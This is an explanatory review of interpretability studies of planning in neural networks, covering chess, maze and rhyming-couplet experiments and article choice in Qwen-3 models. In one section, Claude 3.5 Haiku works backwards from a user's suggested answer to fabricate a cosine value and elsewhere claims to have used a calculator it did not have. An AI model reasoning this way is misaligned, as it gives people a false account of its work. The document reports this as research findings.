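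Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play overrides the correct solution in the last layers. When they steered the network to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles. But on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those for which no layer had produced the solution. There was no solution to override in those cases, so part of the benefit probably comes from making the network more aggressive in positions where aggressive moves tend to be right. Their explanation of why the network loses solutions is therefore less well supported than their evidence that it does.

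For predicting behaviour from a network's internals, it matters more that the network lost the correct line than why it did. A researcher who had found that line in the middle layers would have wrongly predicted that the network would play it.

### Could it all be pattern recognition?

Strong human players recognise thousands of tactical patterns, and a network can presumably do the same. Perhaps Leela has learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to win when a rook can reach h4. Activations at h4 would then affect the choice of the knight move, and a probe could read the rook move from them, even if the network had not worked out any future moves.

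The weaker chess network is the main control against the possibility that Leela recognizes learned patterns instead of looking ahead. The weaker network fails on the puzzles and barely responds to the altered boards, so it can't have learned the patterns involved. But Leela is about 280 times larger and could have learned many more. Testing the probe on a copy of Leela with random weights rules out the possibility that the probe computes the answer by itself, but it can't show how the trained network arrived at the information. The test with the piece heads is harder to explain by pattern recognition, because it suggests that the network represents what a piece will do from a square the piece has not yet reached.

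Cruz found some further evidence against the idea that the network relies on a store of memorised positions. L12H12 responds to the sacrifice pattern whether it occurs at the start of a line or two moves later, which suggests a reusable mechanism. There were exceptions, though, and he describes the mechanism as a kind of pattern matching. He concludes that he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests studying positions that are absent from the training data, or chess with slightly different rules, where familiar patterns would help less.

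Whichever explanation is right, Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose an earlier one. This resembles backward planning in a language model, where a word planned for later shapes the words before it. But Leela's representation of the rook move can't cause it to play that move, as forward planning would require, because the network discards its activations after the knight move and starts again from the new board. The evidence therefore shows look-ahead, or a plan that lasts for a single choice, but not a plan that the network stores and later carries out.

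### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives a small colour picture of the maze at each step. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner instead.

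Whether the mouse reaches the cheese or goes to the corner is partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two split, always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. That distance doesn't affect how long the walk takes, so a planner concerned only with route length would ignore it.

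A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. They then replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze. The mouse's most likely step at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

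In the most striking experiment, the researchers set one activation in one of these channels to a high value, and the mouse often walked towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The network has 32,768 activations at that point.

The control was only partial. The edits worked less well the further the target was from the path between the mouse's start and the top-right corner. The researchers measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step toward a target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would have less than a 3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong turn. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

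Some edits worked in only one direction. The researchers computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it usually made the mouse behave as if the cheese were hidden, but adding it did not make the mouse seek the cheese more strongly. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it did not repel the mouse. The researchers did not expect this asymmetry, which shows that a vector can change behaviour without its reverse having the opposite effect.

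The edits changed where the mouse was heading, which is evidence that the network represents a goal. The rest of the network then produced the steps. Those steps might come from an internal route or from a rule that picks the next step at each square. Editing the destination would redirect the mouse in both cases, so these edits can't show which one the network uses.

### Mazes written as text

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied networks closer to language models. They trained transformers to read a maze as a list of tokens and write out the path one square at a time. The list gives each pair of connected squares, ending each pair with a semicolon, and then gives the start and the target.

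For example, a maze might have four squares, with A connected to B, B to D, and D to C. The text would list these connections as "A B ; B D ; D C ;", then give A as the start and C as the target. The correct answer would be A, B, D, C. The real mazes had up to 49 squares and no loops, so each had exactly one solution. The researchers examined two models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. One solved 96.6% of mazes and the other 94.3%.

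The models build their map in the first layer. At each semicolon, certain attention heads attend to the two squares just before it and copy both into the semicolon's residual stream. The residual stream at the semicolon after "A B" then contains the information that A and B connect, which later layers can read.

To isolate these facts, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into features, much as transcoders do. In both models, each connection had its own feature, and one model also had a general feature for the semicolon. The features largely matched what the attention heads were writing, so two separate methods gave evidence for the same map.

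The researchers then switched connections on and off inside the model without changing the text. In the four-square maze, switching on a connection between A and C should make the model answer "A, C", through the wall. Such edits did change the path, as if the model were solving a different maze. Earlier work on mazes by Michael Ivanitskiy and colleagues used linear probes but did not isolate features with a causal effect. Spies and colleagues suggest that in models with two features per connection, a single direction from a probe also disturbs the general semicolon feature.

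Adding a connection worked better than removing one, possibly because the squares are still in the prompt, so later layers could look up a connection again after it is deleted at the semicolon. If so, this is the same lookup problem that makes patching results hard to interpret in language models.

The models could also handle more connections than they had seen in training, as long as the researchers activated the extra ones internally. The models failed when they received the same connections as a longer text. This suggests that the internal map could hold more connections and that the models had trouble reading the longer list.

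The edits show that these models have a map and use it, but not that they plan. Changing the map would change the path whether a model works out the whole route in advance or only the next square each time. The models' high accuracy does hint that they trace at least part of the route before writing the first step, since at a fork they have to find out which branch leads to the target. To show a plan, a researcher would have to find a representation of a later square on the path, change it while leaving the map and the target alone, and see the model write a different route.

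## Claude 3.5 Haiku and the rhyming couplet

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published an experiment in which they changed a language model's representation of the last word of a line of verse and checked whether the model wrote a different line. The text-maze studies did not include this kind of experiment.

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight production model, when it was already serving more capable models. The researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When Haiku always picks the most likely next token, it continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

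A model that writes one token at a time could produce the second line of a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then looking for a last word that rhymes and makes sense. Or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it. The researchers expected improvisation and set out to show that the model didn't plan, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work. This makes it less likely that they read a plan into an ambiguous result because they hoped to find one.

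### How researchers build an attribution graph

A transformer's attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP layers process the information at each token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to replace the neurons in MLP layers with features that people can label more easily.

The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder learns to reproduce one MLP layer's output from its input, using features that are mostly inactive at any given time. A cross-layer feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the chains researchers have to follow. On one prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

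The features at layer *k* have activations *a*<sub>k</sub> = JumpReLU(*E*<sub>k</sub> *x*<sub>k</sub>), where *x*<sub>k</sub> is the residual stream at that layer, *E*<sub>k</sub> is a matrix of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The estimated MLP output at layer *m* is the sum of *D*<sub>k→m</sub> *a*<sub>k</sub> over all layers *k* ≤ *m*, where each *D* is another learned matrix. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the true output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

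The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers. On average, 235 of them were active at each token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the transcoder missed a substantial part of what the MLP layers compute.

For each prompt, the researchers record the gap between the transcoder's estimate and the real output, and add it back as "error nodes", which affect later features but have no interpretation of their own. They also record each attention head's attention pattern and hold it fixed. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but because the error nodes guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

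With attention fixed, a feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. Each earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a weight, and this product is the strength of one connection in the attribution graph. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature for words that rhyme with "it" has activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature, so it contributes 1.5. A "carrot" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.4 adds 0.8, and an error node subtracts 0.3. The total is 2.0, so "rabbit" becomes active if its threshold is 1. Without the rhyme feature, the total would be 0.5 and "rabbit" would stay inactive.

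Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group related ones by hand, for example by treating several "rabbit" features as a single unit.

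The finished graph is a hypothesis about Haiku, and the researchers test it by intervening in the original model. They suppress a group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their usual values, and inject a group by switching it on at a chosen strength. They choose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they can't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

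### Two rhymes at the newline

Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back through the graph and found that an important part of the path ran through the newline, the token between the two lines of verse. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for words with the same ending sound. These in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then made the model more likely to end the second line with "rabbit".

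Lindsey and colleagues next kept the text fixed up to "His hunger was like a starving" and changed features only at the newline. The table shows some of the most likely continuations they reported.

| Change at the newline | Likely continuations |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7%; rat 6%; bandit 3% |
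| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Replace the "it" rhyme with an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

These results meet the condition for forward planning, because changes at the newline affect the last word even when the words in between stay the same. The last two rows also support the labels on the rhyme features. When the rhyme features were suppressed, the model named animals that could plausibly be starving, but the names no longer rhymed. When features for another rhyme were injected, it named animals with the new sound.

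With both candidates suppressed, the model still produced some rhymes, such as "crab, it" and "bandit". It may therefore be able to improvise a rhyme without a planned word, although the rhyme features at the newline could also have helped.

The researchers then repeated the "green" experiment at each token position, subtracting "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". The probability of "green" rose only when they did this at the newline. Subtracting the two planned words elsewhere should have little effect, since those features are active only at the newline, so adding "green" is the more informative part of the test. If the "green" feature only pushed the model to write "green" next, adding it should have worked best just before the final word, but it had no effect there. The model seems to take its planned ending from the newline, which makes the newline the planning site for this couplet.

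The interventions were strong, however. The researchers suppressed features at 10 or 15 times their usual strength and injected "green" at 15 times. In the Dallas example, injecting California at twice its normal strength was enough to change the answer to Sacramento. The scales may not be strictly comparable, and some of the extra strength may make up for parts of the plan that the transcoder misses. But very strong steering can push a model into states it would never reach by itself. The position sweep reduces this concern, because steering at the same strength had no effect at other tokens.

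### How the planned word shapes the line

To look for backward planning, the researchers built a separate graph for "like", the fourth word of the second line. The "rabbit" features at the newline were also active in this graph, and they promoted features for comparisons that end in a noun, such as "like a starving rabbit".

The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" at the newline and let the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". This is good evidence of backward planning, because the words before the ending also changed and they suit "habit", whereas "His hunger was like a starving habit" would make little sense.

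In a further test, the researchers let the model write the entire second line and sampled 500 versions for each intervention. Without any intervention, 34% ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and only 22% in "rabbit". All 500 versions started from the same prompt, so the activations at the newline were identical, and the different endings came from random sampling of tokens as the model wrote the line. This suggests that the newline holds several possible endings, rather than a firm plan to use "rabbit", and that the opening words of the line help to settle which one the model uses.

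When the researchers suppressed both candidates and injected "green", 73% of the lines ended in "green". When they fixed the text up to "starving", the model could only fit the word into odd phrases such as "gremlin green". When it could write the whole line, it produced more natural phrases, such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". The model therefore adapted the line to an ending the researchers had chosen.

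Part of this effect may instead come from the injected feature making the model more likely to write about green things anywhere in the line. Four of the published example lines end in "sheen" or "red" instead of "green", and all four contain "green" earlier in the line. The paper also reports that the model represents planned words with the ordinary features for those words, which are also active when it reads them. The feature itself doesn't mark "green" as the last word, so that information must come from where the feature is active or from other features.

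Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After the opening line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but breaks the rhyme scheme. One of the four published examples for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature carries some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

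The 70% figure measures how often an ending supplied from outside controls the line, not how often Haiku chooses an ending in advance by itself. As for how often it does, the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may not have had a feature for the planned word.

The second explanation is plausible because transcoders often split a concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A planned word could also be spread over several narrow features that are each hard to recognise.

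### A word that Haiku did not plan

Lindsey and colleagues also describe a case in which Haiku seems to have written a word without planning it. A user tries to hide from the model that a request is about a bomb by asking it to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make one. The model begins its response with "BOMB".

The graph contains separate paths for each letter, such as one that takes the first letter of "Babies" and promotes an output starting with B. Together these paths favour "BOMB", but the model does not combine their results into a representation of a bomb before it writes the word. It almost always gets "BOM" right but has about a 10% chance of writing something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH". These errors would be surprising if it had selected the word "bomb" beforehand.

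A model can therefore produce a correct and meaningful output from several partial computations without a plan for the whole. The researchers had expected something similar in the couplet, with separate paths for rhyme and meaning meeting at the last word. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a plan, but the contrast with the couplet shows that the method doesn't find a plan every time researchers look for one.

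### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The paper's other example of backward planning is an arithmetic problem in which Haiku has to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. The user says they worked out the problem by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, Haiku gives 0.8 as the cosine, which leads to the user's answer, since 0.8 × 5 = 4.

The output alone isn't enough to tell where the 0.8 came from, because if the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which also rounds to 0.8. But in the attribution graph, the 0.8 comes from the suggested answer of 4 and the fact that the next step is to multiply by 5. The model in effect divides 4 by 5 and presents the result as a cosine.

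To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 and division by 5, one group at a time. Each time, the model's response moved away from 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. If the user suggests 3, for example, the model should write 0.6.

A comparison problem, which Haiku can do, requires the square root of 0.64. Its graph shows the model computing the square root of 64 as 8. Changing the suggested answer did not change the result, although the model's response sometimes included second-guessing. In another version of the cosine problem, without a suggested answer, Haiku's response described using a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the answer was probably a guess.

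Lindsey and colleagues treat the couplet and the cosine case as two examples of working backwards from a goal. In both, a later output determines what the model writes before it. But Haiku generated "rabbit" itself, while the 4 remains in the prompt, where the model can look it up. So the cosine case is good evidence that Haiku can arrange an intermediate step to suit a later result, but not that it stores a plan of its own.

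### What the graphs leave out

The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers call them existence proofs and a biased sample. The couplet therefore shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how much it plans in ordinary use. The method also doesn't suit long texts yet, because Anthropic's researchers need several hours to understand how the model processes even a prompt of a few dozen words.

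The method has a serious gap because it holds attention patterns fixed. A graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where the correct answer is B. The graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the prompt, but it doesn't show how the model identified B as correct.

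In both planning cases, the graphs don't explain why the model attends where it does. In the couplet, the graph shows information about the planned word moving from the newline to the end of the line, but not how the model comes to attend to the newline from there. In the cosine problem, it doesn't explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and to add this information to the graphs.

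Other parts of the computation are unexplained because researchers can't trace what produced the error nodes, which influence later features. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

A path in the graph may also not exist in Haiku, because the transcoder learns to imitate the MLP layers' outputs and could produce them by different means. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in the replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction). Over more layers, the differences grew considerably. The cross-layer design could also hide real steps. In the capital-city example, ordinary transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark"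 features strengthening each other over successive layers, but the cross-layer graph does not show this.

Some of the intervention tests are also weaker evidence than they appear to be. The method holds the layers before a chosen point at their altered values, so the direct effects in those layers necessarily match the graph. The researchers usually try several choices of layer and report the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which don't depend on how well the transcoder imitates the model.

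The best-supported claim about the couplet is that changing how the last word is represented at the newline changes both the line's ending and the wording before it. The evidence for the steps in between, from the rhyme sound to "rabbit" and then through comparison features to "like", depends more heavily on the graph. These steps are a plausible account of how the plan works, but Haiku may also use others that the graph omits.

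Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Haiku, because it requires access to the model's activations and Anthropic has not released the weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) gave outsiders a way to build attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, so they can try the same couplet on those. Results so far are less clear-cut. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead.

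## Choosing "a" or "an" in Qwen-3 models of rising size

Rhyming couplets are a demanding test of planning for a small open-weight model, because the test only works if the model can rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen began with a much easier task, choosing between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the first sound of the next word, which a language model has not yet written when it chooses the article. If a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", it has either anticipated the noun or guessed the article.

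Choosing "a" or "an" is about the smallest task that can meet the paper's two conditions for planning. The noun comes two tokens after the prompt, the shortest distance that counts as forward planning. Only the article comes in between, and it has two possible forms, so backward planning is easy to check. In a couplet, by contrast, researchers have to judge whether a whole line suits its ending.

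*We found an neuron in GPT-2* had examined the same question in GPT-2 Large. In a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, a single neuron in a late layer strongly promoted "an". Copying its activation into a run about a lemon tree restored half of the original gap between the scores for "a" and "an". This neuron carries out the last step of the choice, and the study did not fully explain how the model anticipates the noun. GPT-2 Large also rarely chose "an", which was its top prediction 1,500 times in text where the word occurred 12,000 times.

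### Results by size

Hanna and Ameisen wrote descriptions of 458 professions and objects with the help of Claude 4 Sonnet. Of these nouns, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time with no foresight, so the researchers scored the two articles separately. They measured recall, the share of nouns needing a given article for which the model predicts that article.

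They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also ran a 32-billion-parameter model on the tasks, but had no transcoders for studying its internals.

A second task requires the model to choose between "is" and "are". After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should continue "is 1". If more than one animal remains, it should write "are". The 360 examples use numbers from 1 to 9 and ten kinds of animal. "Are" is the more common answer, and all the models handle it well.

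| Parameters | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | above 0.8 | none (always "a") | fails |
| 4 billion | above 0.8 | intermediate | just below chance |
| 8 billion | above 0.8 | intermediate, higher than at 4 billion | perfect |
| 14 billion | above 0.8 | above 0.8 | perfect |

According to the paper's main text, models below 14 billion parameters fail to choose the right verb, but in its detailed results the 8-billion-parameter model chooses correctly every time. The detailed results are probably right, which would mean the two tasks become solvable at different model sizes.

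### Knowing the answer and choosing the wrong word

A small model might write "there are" when there is only one dog because it can't subtract 4 from 5. To check, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb and looked at the number that came next. With the correct verb, every model gave the correct number. With the wrong verb, the small models still gave the correct number almost every time, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the arithmetic and failed only to make the verb agree with the result.

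The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were more sensitive to agreement between the verb and the number, even when it led them to a wrong answer. When given the wrong verb, they often changed the number to match it, and after "is" they tended to write "1" whatever the sum.

This test shows that the small models can produce the number when it is the next token, but not that they had already worked it out one token earlier, when they chose the verb. A model that doesn't plan, and does the subtraction only after writing "are", would give the same results.

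The same check on nouns is harder to interpret, because a description can fit more than one word. Given the correct article, all the models produced the intended noun more than 60% of the time, and the larger ones more than 80%. Given the wrong article, the best models still produced it in 30 to 40% of cases, as in "a accountant". But if a model anticipated "bookkeeper" instead, "a" would be correct and the scoring would still count it as a failure. Recall of "an" may therefore understate how often a model anticipates some noun.

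### Finding the planning features

The researchers then built attribution graphs for the prompts. In the 14-billion model's graph for the financial-records prompt, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before the model has written "an" or "accountant". They activate features that promote "a" or "an", and these raise the score of "an". As in Haiku, the features for the planned word are the same ones that ordinarily represent it.

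Labelling features by hand would have been too slow for hundreds of prompts, so Hanna and Ameisen wrote a rule. A feature counts as a planning feature if it is active at the last token of the prompt and either directly promotes the planned word or its beginning, or has the planned word in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most. Manual inspection identified much the same features.

More of the influence in the graph passed through these features when the models correctly chose "an" than when they wrongly chose "a", but the share was never large. Most of the influence probably comes from features that promote articles in general, not "a" or "an" specifically.

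### Removing and boosting the features

The researchers set the planning features to zero on prompts that a model got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong. For nouns that take "an", zeroing the features made the correct article less likely and boosting them made it much more likely. Both changes had almost no effect for nouns that take "a".

This asymmetry makes sense if models default to "a", the more common article, and need information about the noun only to write "an". A correct "a" is therefore not evidence of planning, so the evidence has to come from the 105 nouns that take "an".

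Zeroing alone would be weak evidence, because almost any damage to a model could make it fall back on its default. Boosting is more convincing because it moves the model away from the default. As a control, the researchers made the same changes to equal numbers of randomly chosen features active at the same token. Zeroing random features occasionally did harm, but boosting them did not improve the choice of article.

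A stricter control would boost features for a different noun and check whether the article matches that noun. Hanna and Ameisen did something close to this in Chinese. A number in Chinese needs a measure word that depends on the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". They suppressed the planning features in one sentence and switched on those from another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. These percentages are rough, since the test used only ten sentences, chosen because the larger models handled them well. But Chinese has many measure words, so a random disturbance would rarely produce the right one.

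### Could the noun act on the article directly?

The "accountant" feature might promote "an" without any intermediate step. Suppose, with invented scores, that the sentence so far gives "a" 5 points and "an" 4, and that the feature adds 2 points to "an" only because the noun's direction in the activations happens to resemble that of its article. "An" then wins by 6 to 5.

To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again but held all other features at their original values, so the change could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of their influence must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". A purely direct effect would arguably still have met the two conditions as worded, since one representation would have caused both words, but it would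 have been little more than a fixed association.

In another experiment, the researchers boosted planning features while the models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. The noun's representation seems to produce the right article mainly where the sentence already calls for one.

### What "nascent" means

Hanna and Ameisen call the planning mechanisms of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models "nascent". To find out what these models lacked, they counted the planning features active on prompts that need "an".

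The two smallest models had few active planning features on any prompt. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many when they chose the right article and far fewer when they chose the wrong one. The 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. The mid-sized models therefore have the parts of the mechanism but don't always activate them.

A mechanism could also be incomplete because the planning features lack connections to the features for "a" and "an". The researchers did not count those connections, but the boosting experiment worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so at least some must exist. Boosting can't fix every failure, because multiplying an inactive feature by five still gives zero. The 14-billion-parameter model's remaining errors need another explanation, since its planning features were active when it made them.

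The counts depend on the transcoders, which had the same number of features per layer for every model and may not have captured each model equally well. The transcoders could have missed some of the features that seem absent from the smallest models.

### Is "an accountant" a single phrase?

A sceptic could say that none of this is planning. Many words take several tokens, and we don't usually call it planning when a model writes the first half of a word before the second. Perhaps the model stores "an accountant" as one long word and writes "an" because the word starts that way.

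Hanna and Ameisen reply that models show the same pattern in the verb task, when they write "there is 1 dog", and that it is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1" as a word. The reply has some force, because the number comes from a subtraction and the verb belongs to the grammar of the whole sentence. But it isn't decisive, because "there is 1" is also a common string of words.

Two other results count against the sceptic. The graphs contain separate features for the noun and the article, which a stored phrase would not need. Models also sometimes write "accountant" even after the researchers have supplied "a", so the noun doesn't depend on having "an" before it. A cleaner test would put an adjective between the article and the noun, as in "a careful accountant". A stored phrase would push the model towards "an", which is wrong here, while a planner would have to take the adjective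 into account.

### The weaker result in Spanish

Spanish articles must match the gender of their nouns. The correct completion of "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) is "el pulpo" (the octopus). Of the 411 nouns in this test, 223 take "el" and 188 take "la".

Recall of "la" rose with size but never passed 0.6, and no model was perfect even on "el". Zeroing or boosting the planning features had little effect, mainly because so few were active. The active ones often responded to the English word, which may be part of the problem. "Octopus", for example, has no grammatical gender, so the model would have to get the gender from somewhere else. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is less capable in Spanish than in English or Chinese. A model that plans its articles in one language doesn't necessarily do so in another.

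### What five sizes can say about larger models

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model was a good guide to one more than three times its size. Their mechanisms are similar, and boosting the same kind of feature helps both. The smallest models would have been poor guides, since a researcher who studied only the 0.6-billion model would have found almost no planning features and might have concluded that Qwen-3 doesn't plan. Finding a mechanism in a small model is therefore more informative about larger models than failing to find one.

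Factors other than size also matter. Hanna and Ameisen compared the instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to follow requests, with base models of the same sizes. The base models were slightly better at "an", but none reached high recall of "is", although they could do the arithmetic. Nainani and colleagues found planning on some programming tasks in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, even though the Qwen-3 model of similar size never wrote "an".

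*What's the plan?* reports that planning starts at an even smaller model size. The researchers tested 23 models from four families, including Qwen-3, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", computed the average difference in activations between questions about one and questions about the other, and added this difference to the activations at the end of a question. In all 23 models, the answers shifted towards the new noun, and the choice of "a" or "an" shifted with them.

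The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model chooses the right article unaided, while *What's the plan?* tested whether steering can change the choice at all. The steering test used questions that were easy for small models and prompts that showed both articles in use. Its steering is also less specific, because it uses the average difference between "elephant" questions and "whale" questions. That difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets, possibly including the article itself, so it can't show that the noun's representation causes the article. The finding that "an" requires 14 billion parameters is best read as a result for one model family on one test.

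The trend suggests that much larger models should be at least as good at looking one word ahead, but it can't support a forecast about longer plans. The 14-billion-parameter model already scores near the top of the scale on this task, so a better planner would score about the same. That model also shows little backward planning in couplets, despite its success with articles. The trend may not hold in other model families either. *Where's the Plan?* found that only Gemma-3-27B, among more than ten models from three families, causally relied on the rhyme information that probes could read in couplets.

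Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training explains why planning appears only in larger models. During ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each token of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still continues from the "an" in the text rather than from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it has generated itself, so a bad early choice can make the rest of the text worse, and there may be more pressure to plan. If they are right, a large model with a lot of reinforcement learning could plan further ahead than its size alone would suggest. They did not test this, and their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models can't settle the question, because the tuned models did better on one task and slightly worse on the other.

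## The rhyming couplet in open-weight models

Writing a couplet is harder for a model than choosing an article, because the rhyme usually comes about eight tokens after the end of the first line and the model can fill the gap in many ways. When researchers changed the planned word at the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku, both the rhyme and the wording before it changed. Five studies from 2026 looked for the same effect in open-weight models and reached conflicting conclusions.

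### Swapping the rhyme in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen first checked whether Qwen-3 models can rhyme. They had the 32-billion-parameter model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, so that the models could not recite couplets from their training data. Each model then wrote a second line, and the researchers checked the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page". The smallest models rhymed much less often.

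The researchers then tried to replace the rhyme. Qwen-3 tends to represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. At the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied these features by −3 and switched on the features of a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly high given that they often fail to rhyme without steering.

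Backward planning also requires the model to choose words before the rhyme that suit it. Suppose a first line ends in "fright" and the model would normally continue "and hoped the dawn would bring the light". If steering towards "fear" made it write "and felt the danger drawing near", it would have changed the earlier words to suit the new rhyme. If it instead wrote "and hoped the dawn would bring the cheer", it would have changed only the last word.

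Steering changed the earlier words in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models more than random sampling would. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen deleted the last word of the original and steered lines, then had the model complete each line while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the steered line did not seem to fit the new rhyme any better.

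This test could miss a weak plan. The steering stayed on throughout, so a model that is good at finding a rhyme at the last moment could complete either line. When the researchers turned the steering off, the models completed the steered lines with the original rhyme about 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the original lines. This could mean the steered lines suited the original rhyme less well, but the researchers had kept only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully, which inflates the figure for the original lines. The results for the two larger models are only slight evidence of planning.

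### A circuit that finds the rhyme late

Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model to see where the rhymes came from. In one couplet, the 14-billion-parameter model completed the first line, "Fury burns where calm once stayed", with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan for its ending. Partway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active. They make attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's ending. The heads bring the "-ayed" features from there into the second line, and these raise the scores of rhyming words until the model writes "laid".

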